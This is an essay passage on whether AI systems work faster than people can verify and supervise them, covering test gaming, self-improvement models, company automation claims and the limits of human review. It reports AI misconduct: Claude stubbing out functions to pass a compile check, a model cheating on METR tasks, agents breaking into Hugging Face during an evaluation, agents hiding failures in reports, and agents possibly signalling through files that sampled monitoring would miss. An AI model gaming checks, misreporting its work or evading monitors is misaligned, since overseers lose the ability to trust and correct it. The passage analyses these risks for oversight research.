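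The queue has grown since. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is right before releasing it. Reading it once at ten pages a working day would take over five months.

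When OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without experts. Developers have a strong reason to prefer tasks that can be checked automatically, since they can also use the checks to train the model. TechSpot points out that this kind of training is harder where right and wrong are less clear-cut, as in creative work or ethical questions.

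### When a fast test passes bad work

Lean can confirm that code proves the statement written in it, but not that this statement means the same as the one in the accompanying paper. This matters for the most famous of OpenAI's results, its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which took the model 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two versions and showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean code is not a faithful translation. For example, one lemma in OpenAI's paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves, so the successful check gives no assurance that the lemma is correct as printed.

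Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution and the problem is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the check verified one proof while mathematicians spent weeks trying to understand the other. They were still working through the paper at the end of October, seven weeks after a system produced and checked its answer in 105 hours.

Bun's tests had gaps too. The new Rust version passed all of them but still had 19 known faults that the old Zig version didn't have. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a certain kind of internal check always runs in Zig, but the nearest equivalent in Rust is left out of the finished product. In one place the programmers had written a necessary step inside such a check, so the version used for debugging worked correctly but the finished product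 skipped the step.

Sumner also saw Claude satisfy a test without doing the work. When he asked it to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compile because they do nothing. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours. The full test suite would probably have exposed the stand-ins later, but in a project that relied on the compiler alone, they would have counted as progress.

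METR had a more serious version of the problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model cheated on some of the tasks. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. They differ by a factor of about 24, which is several times larger than most of the improvements between successive models that such measurements are meant to detect.

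Running more cycles makes a flawed test less reliable. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 finds a way to pass without doing the work. A person who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a system that makes 10,000 is almost certain to. If only one attempt in 10,000 passes by doing the work, ten of every eleven passes will be false. The share of false passes rises as the task gets harder, because real successes become rarer while the trick stays just as easy to find. When developers use the same test for training, each false pass makes the next one more likely.

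A tester can close one loophole, but a system that runs thousands of test cycles overnight may find another by morning. It may also act outside the test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

### The objection from a slow world

Most questions about the world can't be answered with a fast automatic test. In 2008 Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, aiming it at people who expected superhuman AI to cure ageing or master physics almost overnight. To find out whether a treatment extends human life, researchers have to wait and see how long people live. Learning how particles behave requires a collider, and a physicist a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new without one. Kelly accepted that AI would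 speed up science, but he argued that cells and machines work at their own pace and that any simulation of them has to be compared with the real thing at that pace.

Critics of Bostrom have made a similar point about the speed of science in general, and it also applies to Koch's example of an AI that develops general relativity in an hour. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, but even a mind that ran a million times as fast as his would have had to wait for the eclipse of May 1919 to carry out its best-known test, which measured how much the sun bends starlight.

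In a 2016 talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski applied the objection to the AI itself. He argued that even the cleverest people start out helpless and need years of contact with the world to become competent, and that an AI learning from the world would have to watch events that take seconds or longer. With only people to talk to at first, it would also have to develop at roughly their pace. This prediction has held up badly in one respect, since language models learned a great deal from text that people had already written, and programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against copies of themselves. It has held up better for skills that require long contact with particular people or places, because no one has found a way to speed up that contact.

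The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and adopting those products. Adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change, and they expect it to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity, one of their precedents, took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to reorganise their buildings and their work to suit it.

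Anthropic, which expects very fast progress in AI itself, accepts much of this. It concedes in its article that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner. The disagreement is about how much important work has to wait for such things.

### Ways round a slow test

Simulation replaces a slow test with a calculation. An engineer can try a thousand wing designs on a computer and build only the best five, which saves a lot of time even if each real test takes as long as ever. But the simulation still has to be checked against reality, as Kelly points out. OpenAI found that its robot hand did much worse in reality than in simulation. Simulation works best where people already understand the subject well enough to write down its rules, and at the edge of research they often don't.

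Better-chosen experiments reduce the number of cycles instead of their length. A project that needs twelve month-long tests in sequence takes a year, but a team that chooses its tests well enough to need only four finishes in four months. If one of 1,000 components is faulty, finding it by testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. If a single test can show whether the fault lies in a given half of the remaining components, ten tests are enough, because ten halvings reduce 1,000 possibilities to one. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person also has the equivalent of about eight years to plan between monthly results. How much this helps depends on how well it thinks, and at some point more planning must add little.

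Old data can help as well. Einstein had some evidence for his theory before the eclipse, because the theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. A fast reader might find many such cases in the existing literature. Running tests side by side is another way to learn more each month, as far as laboratories, money and volunteers allow.

The strongest answer to the objection is that some fields have almost no slow steps. Software is the obvious example, and AI development is largely software work, although its experiments also need a great deal of computing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse therefore expect faster progress where researchers can rely on reasoning and computation than where they have to wait for physical experiments. They ask readers to imagine a century of discoveries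 arriving in a decade while people and institutions work at their usual speed. A law that takes three years to pass would then pass after the equivalent of thirty years of technical change.

The slow-world objection, if it is right, gives good reason to doubt that AI will transform medicine or manufacturing in a few months, but it doesn't defeat the speed argument. If institutions also keep their own pace, the objection supports premise 6, that human review and decision don't speed up to match. Slow adoption protects people only where they wait for the evidence before they adopt something, and competition can push them to adopt it sooner.

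### From more code to finished software

Even in software, writing code is only one step. A 2026 study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law can help interpret these figures. If the tools made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, a 30% rise in releases would imply that coding took a little over a third of the time needed for a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. The calculation is crude, because 2.8 times (a 180% increase) is the top of the range and the study counts activity and releases, not hours. Some of the extra activity may be of little value. Firms may also get better at the other steps, much as factory owners eventually rearranged their buildings.

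Individual projects show similar delays. Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck, since its people now have more code to review than they can comfortably handle. In Project Glasswing, the company's effort to find security holes in important software, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks, so the slow part of the work is now repairing them. A known vulnerability is still a danger until someone repairs it, perhaps a greater one if other people's models can find it too.

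The Bun port took 11 days, but its release took longer. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May and then put it through 11 rounds of security review. His team also tested Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files, on random input 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using the new version on 17 June. On 19 July, 66 days after the merge, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained it and noted that Bun's own users could still get it only through the preview channel.

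### Errors that take time to show

Slow physical processes can delay the damage from an error, but they can also make the error harder to correct. People have longer to prevent harm that has to pass through a factory or a clinical trial. But if the evidence of an error has to come the same way, they learn of it late, and a fast system can do a lot of further work in the meantime. Suppose a design flaw shows up only after 30 days. By then, a human team that makes two changes a day will have made 60, while a system that makes 200 a day will have made 6,000, and someone will have to work out which of them depend on the flaw.

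OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after publishing them. By then, a wrong sign in one had spread to the other two. If a referee had taken a year to find the error, the model could have kept using the result in new proofs throughout that year.

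## Whether faster researchers mean faster AI progress

Premise 5 is that faster thinking, more copies and compressed practice make AI development itself faster. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, but researchers still have to test their ideas on scarce chips. If a company's researchers thought 30 times as fast, its models might improve 20 times as fast or only twice as fast, and experts disagree about which is more likely. The answer matters for supervision because faster progress leaves people less time to study each model before the next one arrives. If a developer releases a new model every nine months and progress then triples in speed, that time falls to three months.

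### From a faster researcher to a better model

A researcher thinks of a better way to train models, writes the code, runs an experiment and studies the result. If the idea works, the company uses it to train its next model. That model may be better at research than the last one, so it helps find the next idea.

This loop can lose speed at every step. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would only make the project twice as fast. Faster researchers may also propose more experiments than the company's chips can run. The easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more work. A new model takes weeks or months to train and can't help with research until then. People can also slow the loop, as Anthropic has found with code review.

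*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a delay, which is the time before a gain in ability leads to faster research, and a loss, because only part of the gain may survive the process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. For example, if a 1% improvement in algorithms makes models 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability makes researchers find improvements 0.5% faster, the loop has a strength of 0.4.

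Past discoveries also make new ones easier or harder to find, which adds a second loop. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no more people or chips. If they add up to less than 1, AI can still speed up research, but progress slows again unless the company keeps adding people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that Good's intelligence explosion has to follow once machines can design better machines, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

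### Thirty copies of every researcher

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, quantifies this loop. A software intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems that can replace human researchers rapidly improve AI software, which here means everything except chips, including algorithms and training data. Forethought imagines an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much thinking.

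The model keeps the number of chips fixed. It also assumes that nobody pauses the work to let people understand the new systems or check that they are safe, so it shows how fast progress could go if people made no attempt to keep up. Four numbers determine the result:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
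| Returns to parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up happens as soon as the AI researchers start work. After that, *r* determines whether progress gets faster or slower. It is the number of times that software doubles in quality when the total research done so far doubles. The number *p* is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

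2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before. With the median values, that is about 3% less time. Forethought also assumes that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. At the median it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, and progress starts to slow.

Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, and counted how often several years of AI progress at the recent rate fitted into a short period:

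| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

The one-year figures are close to what the assumed initial speed-up would produce on its own. Forethought credits half of recent AI progress to software and half to more chips. Three years of progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement, which means an average speed-up of six if it is to happen in one year. In the range that Forethought chose, the initial speed-up is above six 60% of the time. Ten years of progress in one year requires a speed-up of 20, and the initial speed-up is above that 17% of the time. The feedback loop must speed up progress in some runs and fade in others, so that it changes the one-year totals little. It matters more over four months, in which the initial speed-up alone would produce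 three years of progress only 21% of the time, about half as often as the full model.

So most of the argument is about where the initial speed-up comes from. Forethought's estimates include 10, 15, 21 and 28 times, and it chose a median of 8 to be cautious. The estimate of 15 comes from a simple economic formula in which having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast and having them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, which together give about 15. Thinking speed has the larger effect because it avoids the efficiency lost when more researchers work in parallel. The estimates of 10 and 28 both come from interviews with the same five people, so they are less independent than they look.

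The value of *r* is less certain. Forethought started from 1.4, a figure for image-recognition software, and doubled it because better training methods also make models more capable. It raised the result to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, then lowered it in three steps to 1.2. Each adjustment involves judgement, and a modest change to one or two of them would put *r* below 1. The estimated distance to the limits is also partly based on a guess that the first AI researchers will need about 10,000 times as much computing to train as a person's brain uses in a lifetime of learning.

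Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. It says that keeping the number of chips fixed makes the model's estimates too low, but that weaker AI systems may find the easy improvements before full automation, which would make the explosion smaller. A version of the model in which AI takes over research gradually gives a 32% chance of ten years' progress in one year, instead of 18%, mainly because it uses more optimistic values. Overall, Forethought thinks progress could easily be three times as fast for a year, and might be ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new kind of AI.

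### A company with slow researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the initial speed-up from the other direction. Instead of asking what a company could do with very fast researchers, they ask how badly it would do with slow ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote most of the piece, compares three imaginary companies. Greenblatt and Lifland give them all the same total amount of computing:

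| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | all at today's median for a leading AI company | similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | all at the level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

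AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so its 50 years pass in one calendar year. Chips would seem 50 times slower to these researchers, so the table gives the company 200,000 chips instead of ten million.

Greenblatt expects most readers to think that SlowCorp would get much less done than NormalCorp. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The change from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the change from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he concludes that AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that faster researchers would hardly help has to explain why speeding researchers up would matter so much less than slowing them down.

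One possible explanation is that today's companies have about as many researchers as their chips can keep busy. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a farm with a hundredth of the water loses most of its crop, but a farm with a hundred times as much gains little. He doubts that AI research is like this, because researchers now have over ten million times as much computing power as they had in 2012 and still make good use of it. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, and who could use the same argument to wrongly conclude that research at human speed would be hardly any faster than theirs.

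Greenblatt considers several other differences between the two steps. Each added worker brings a smaller gain, so he made AutomatedCorp's staff 50 times larger than NormalCorp's but SlowCorp's only five times smaller. People also need time to get started, so he accepts that cutting a year to a week probably hurts more than stretching it to 50 years helps. And SlowCorp loses its best researchers, who may matter most, while AutomatedCorp only gains more people of that quality.

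One reader's objection seems harder to answer. AI companies have built their methods around the staff and chips they have. Those methods would suit SlowCorp badly, since it would have 625,000 chips per researcher and couldn't finish an ordinary training run in a week. A SlowCorp that had always worked under these limits would have developed different methods, such as training runs that finish in a day. It would probably still be slower than NormalCorp, but how much slower is very hard to guess. This weakens the thought experiment, which relies on a confident guess about SlowCorp. The objection doesn't show that AutomatedCorp would be slow, though, because AutomatedCorp would have decades of thinking time to adapt its own methods.

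### How far thinking can replace chips

Most of the disagreement is about how much researchers need experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If researchers need those experiments to tell good ideas from bad ones, thinking faster mostly adds to the number of experiments waiting for chips.

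Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a scenario with 30 copies of every worker, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing kept growing at its usual rate. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. They thought AI progress would be between two and 20 times as fast, far less than the 900-fold increase in thinking.

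Their individual answers varied widely. One expected three years of progress to take two years, and another expected 60 years of progress to take three years. A third thought three years of progress would take less than four months, but ten years of progress would still take three or four years because the speed-up would fade. They disagreed most about the gain from setting better priorities for staff and chips. One thought it would speed up a whole project by only 5%, while another thought it could make the project 10 to 100 times as fast. Their estimates for running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from a 5% speed-up to a tenfold one. Forethought found all five through its own professional contacts and says they probably represent researchers who expect fast progress.

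Economists describe the issue with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and computing matter equally at first, and a company gets 900 times as much thinking with the same chips. Ignoring losses from crowding, a standard formula gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 240 times |
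| 1 | 30 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

In the last row, even unlimited thinking would only double the research effort. Forethought's model uses an elasticity of exactly 1, which Forethought says is an important assumption.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025, using data on leading AI companies and changes in the relative prices of staff and chips. Their two methods gave opposite answers. When they counted all the computing available for experiments, thinking and chips looked easy to substitute for each other. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest models, companies seemed to need both together. In their joint paper with Cunningham and others, they call these findings inconclusive.

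The second method reflects an objection that readers also raised against SlowCorp. Companies have far more chips than in 2012, but their largest models have also grown, so the number of full-scale experiments they can run has hardly changed. If only those experiments are informative, we can learn little from the growth in computing since 2012 about whether thinking can replace chips. One reader asked whether anyone could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which came out in 2019. Models that small may be too weak for the techniques behind reasoning models to work. One interviewed researcher made the same point about training models on human feedback.

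Greenblatt replied that a company could build a smaller final model. If it used a thousandth of the computing power for its main training run, it could carry out many experiments at nearly full scale. He estimated this would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which very fast researchers might soon recover. The objector agreed that the plan could work.

Some algorithms also help only when a company has enough computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping beyond a certain point unless training runs also get bigger. Evidence from other researchers suggests that real algorithmic progress depends partly on scale, with algorithms improving about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would make less progress than past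 trends suggest.

A company wouldn't have to keep using the same set of chips. Several of the interviewed researchers expected it to use some of its AI workers to earn money for more chips or to design better ones. But new chips come from factories, which take much longer to build than software. Even with plenty of chips, Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once might apply.

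### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* against the claim that self-improving machines will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so believing in it requires very good evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead.

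Faster researchers may not bring proportionally faster AI progress, partly because good ideas get harder to find. By the 2010s, the computer industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of components on a chip at the same rate. A process with many parts can also stall when one of them stops improving, and physical limits on energy and hardware could slow progress too. Thorstad also points out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, needed exponentially more computing power to keep improving by the same number of rating points.

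Forethought's model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, which is one of the things *r* measures. Progress accelerates only if the AI workforce improves fast enough to make up for it. Chip companies had to hire and train every extra researcher, whereas better AI software would make thousands of AI researchers more productive at once. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, past progress in algorithms was too weak to sustain itself without additional loops, which gives Thorstad's argument some support. The case for acceleration therefore depends on how much AI adds to research.

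His point about steady gains is less damaging than it looks, because a steady rise in a score can mean a much faster rise in usefulness. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, using ten times as much computation in training adds about 15 points. If each point made researchers 10% more productive, 15 points would make them about four times as productive.

Thorstad may well be right that nothing will accelerate for long. Chalmers's speed explosion requires each improvement to be no harder than the last, and the evidence from chips suggests otherwise. But Premise 5 requires much less, because even if progress went three times as fast for only a year or two, people would have far less time than usual to study each new system during that period.

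### What AI companies report

By September 2026, AI was doing a lot of the work at the leading companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index Anthropic made to track this, using a scale from Epoch that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, one step below full autonomy, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached this level for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

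These figures are self-reported. Anthropic based them on internal records, including messages between employees, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method other companies could use to produce comparable numbers.

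The index measures how much of the work Claude does, not how fast Anthropic's models improve. Anthropic also looked for a change in the pace of progress and found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. The two results are consistent. If Claude led a quarter of the work and did that part instantly, and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about a third faster. The real effect is harder to calculate because Claude also helps with most of the rest. But a large increase in AI's share of the work has not yet produced an equally large increase in speed.

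OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September 2026, when it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. This too is the company's own measurement. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at results on OpenAI's real research tasks and found them flat. Companies can report increasing automation while their systems improve little at the hardest parts of research.

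In July 2026, an independent experiment by Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, using unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two cases can't show how often agents fail, but they show that doing the engineering is not enough to produce acceptable research. If agents produce experiments quickly but people still have to throw out the conclusions, faster engineering may not lead to faster progress.

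Anthropic has some evidence that judgement is improving as well. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. This is again a company's test of its own model, and choosing well between options is easier than deciding what to study.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

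Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures to estimate whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of points gained from better algorithms

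The product has to exceed 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return to research is 1. The third number is about 6.5. One extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least

1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%.

To test this, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Later, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about ten times as productive.

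On these figures the loop is too weak to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it is self-reported and covers only human work, which is one of several inputs to research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point if the survey covered the same improvement in models.

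The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and no other change, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% implied by Anthropic's survey. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used for AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. The calculation suggests that a runaway loop is unlikely at present, but it can't rule one out.

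The loop could also become strong enough for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model uses equal amounts of computing for two processes, and AI makes one of them 52 times as efficient, the gain Claude Mythos Preview achieved on Anthropic's code exercise. The total computing needed falls by slightly less than half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is better at improving some parts of training than others. They also think AI progress could accelerate first in areas where computers can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics, without making AI much more useful elsewhere.

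Better data would help more than better theory. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. If they said that doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, then chips are probably already what limits progress.

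## Whether people can supervise systems that work faster than they read

AI may not yet be able to sustain its own development, but it already produces some kinds of work faster than people can check it. According to premise 6, people don't understand, review and decide correspondingly faster. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, because people don't read much faster than they did a century ago. But it supports the argument from speed only where supervision depends on how fast people read and think, which it often doesn't. For example, in the best-documented AI incident of 2026, the break-in came two weeks after a warning that staff investigated.

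### Four delays

To correct an error, people have to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act. The time this takes, *H*, has to be shorter than *D*, the time until the damage becomes irreversible.

Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong customer records. A customer complains after 40 minutes, an engineer takes 15 minutes to trace the problem, a manager takes 4 minutes to agree to a shutdown, and the shutdown takes 1 minute, so *H* is an hour. The company loses 60 records if the agent deletes one a minute, and 6,000 if it deletes a hundred a minute. A faster off switch would save at most a minute, while an alarm that went off after ten deletions would save most of the 40 minutes before the complaint. If the company keeps nightly copies of its records for a month, *D* is about a month for most records, and even the faster agent does little lasting harm.

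Noticing the problem is often the longest delay. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone noticed, as Srikumar and Nguyen report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026). *D* may be only the few minutes someone needs to copy the exposed data.

### Before, during or after the action

If a person has to approve each action in advance, the agent can't do harm while the person is still thinking, so *H* can be any length. But waiting for approval slows the agent down. An agent that takes 20 seconds to prepare each action and then waits 30 seconds for approval completes 576 actions in an eight-hour day. Making the agent ten times as fast raises this only to 900, because the person still takes 30 seconds.

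A person can instead watch the agent and stop it when something goes wrong, but the agent then keeps acting during all four delays. The last option is to review the work afterwards. This is fine for a draft report or a change to software that nobody is using yet, but it is little help once the agent has sent money to a stranger or published a secret.

Writers on AI call the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop". A human can still be in the loop when an agent is fast, because an action such as a payment can wait for a signature. But people can't approve every step and also keep most of the speed, so they have to choose which steps are worth waiting for. An opinion piece published by Mondaq goes too far when it argues that keeping a human in the loop has become impossible for the most complex and consequential agents because people can't follow the agents'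 actions in time.

### Sixteen million words a day

OpenAI's Ultrafast service writes up to 750 tokens a second. An agent that kept this up for eight hours would write

750 × 28,800 = 21.6 million tokens,

or about 16 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 1,080 hours to read them, which is 135 eight-hour days. At the Standard rate of about 54 tokens a second, the same agent would write about 1.2 million words, and reading them would still take nearly ten days. Real agents write less than this because they spend part of the day waiting for other software. On the other hand, checking a piece of reasoning takes longer than reading it.

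Supervisors don't need to read everything an agent writes. Most of it is working material, such as abandoned plans and repeated attempts, and a supervisor mainly needs to know what the agent did and what it produced. Companies may not even want to store the rest. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that logging every step its agents take would be impractically expensive for a bank, and they recommend watching an agent that checks loan applications more closely than one that summarises meetings. People who monitor computer networks made similar compromises long ago, sometimes recording only one packet of data in every thousand.

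Whether a sample is good enough depends on how common the problem is. If reviewers read a random fraction *f* of the agents' records, and *k* of the agents have misbehaved, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

A 1% sample has a 1% chance of including a misbehaving agent if only one has misbehaved, a 63% chance if a hundred have, and a 99.9% chance if 700 have. Sampling therefore works well for finding a habit that many copies share, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous act. It can also miss a pattern that is visible only across several records. For example, a file left in an odd place looks like clutter in one agent's record, but if a thousand agents leave such files, they may be exchanging messages.

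Summaries leave out whatever the summariser thought unimportant or had a reason to hide. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures in their reports or misstated the reasons for their actions. It also cites a study of experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Relying on the plan saves a lot of reading, but it fails when the agent departs from the plan.

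Automatic alarms can direct people to the parts worth reading, but someone still has to judge the alarms. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Checking 2,000 alerts a day at three minutes each would take more than twelve people working full time.

### Twice the code, half the comments

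The most detailed evidence on what happens to human review when output grows comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

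| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved twice as many as before without commenting.

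People at the company did more reviewing than before but still fell behind. The share of pull requests with commented reviews fell from 39% to 21%, but because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number of commented reviews rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate also fell only a little, but that is weaker evidence of quality because review had become more lenient or automatic. The researchers don't claim that quality held up in every way, since these measures miss security holes, service failures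 and code that will be hard to maintain.

If human comments had been catching many serious errors, cutting their share nearly in half should have let more errors through. Perhaps the lost comments caught little, or the automated reviewers caught the same mistakes, or the damage hasn't surfaced yet. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, and they have very different implications for premise 6.

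It also doesn't show that AI by itself doubled anyone's output. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI, adjusting for company-wide changes in the same month, and their main estimate of the gain is 1.46 times. Other methods gave smaller figures. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the company didn't limit their spending on it, so He and colleagues think the gains are probably larger than most firms would get.

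The company may have been limited more by its developers' attention than by their reading speed. Forty-four pull requests a month per developer is about two per working day, and half of them changed no more than about 61 lines. If every developer had reviewed two a day, people could have checked everything, though they would have written less code themselves. Instead, the company let most of the extra work skip human review. When people did review AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author.

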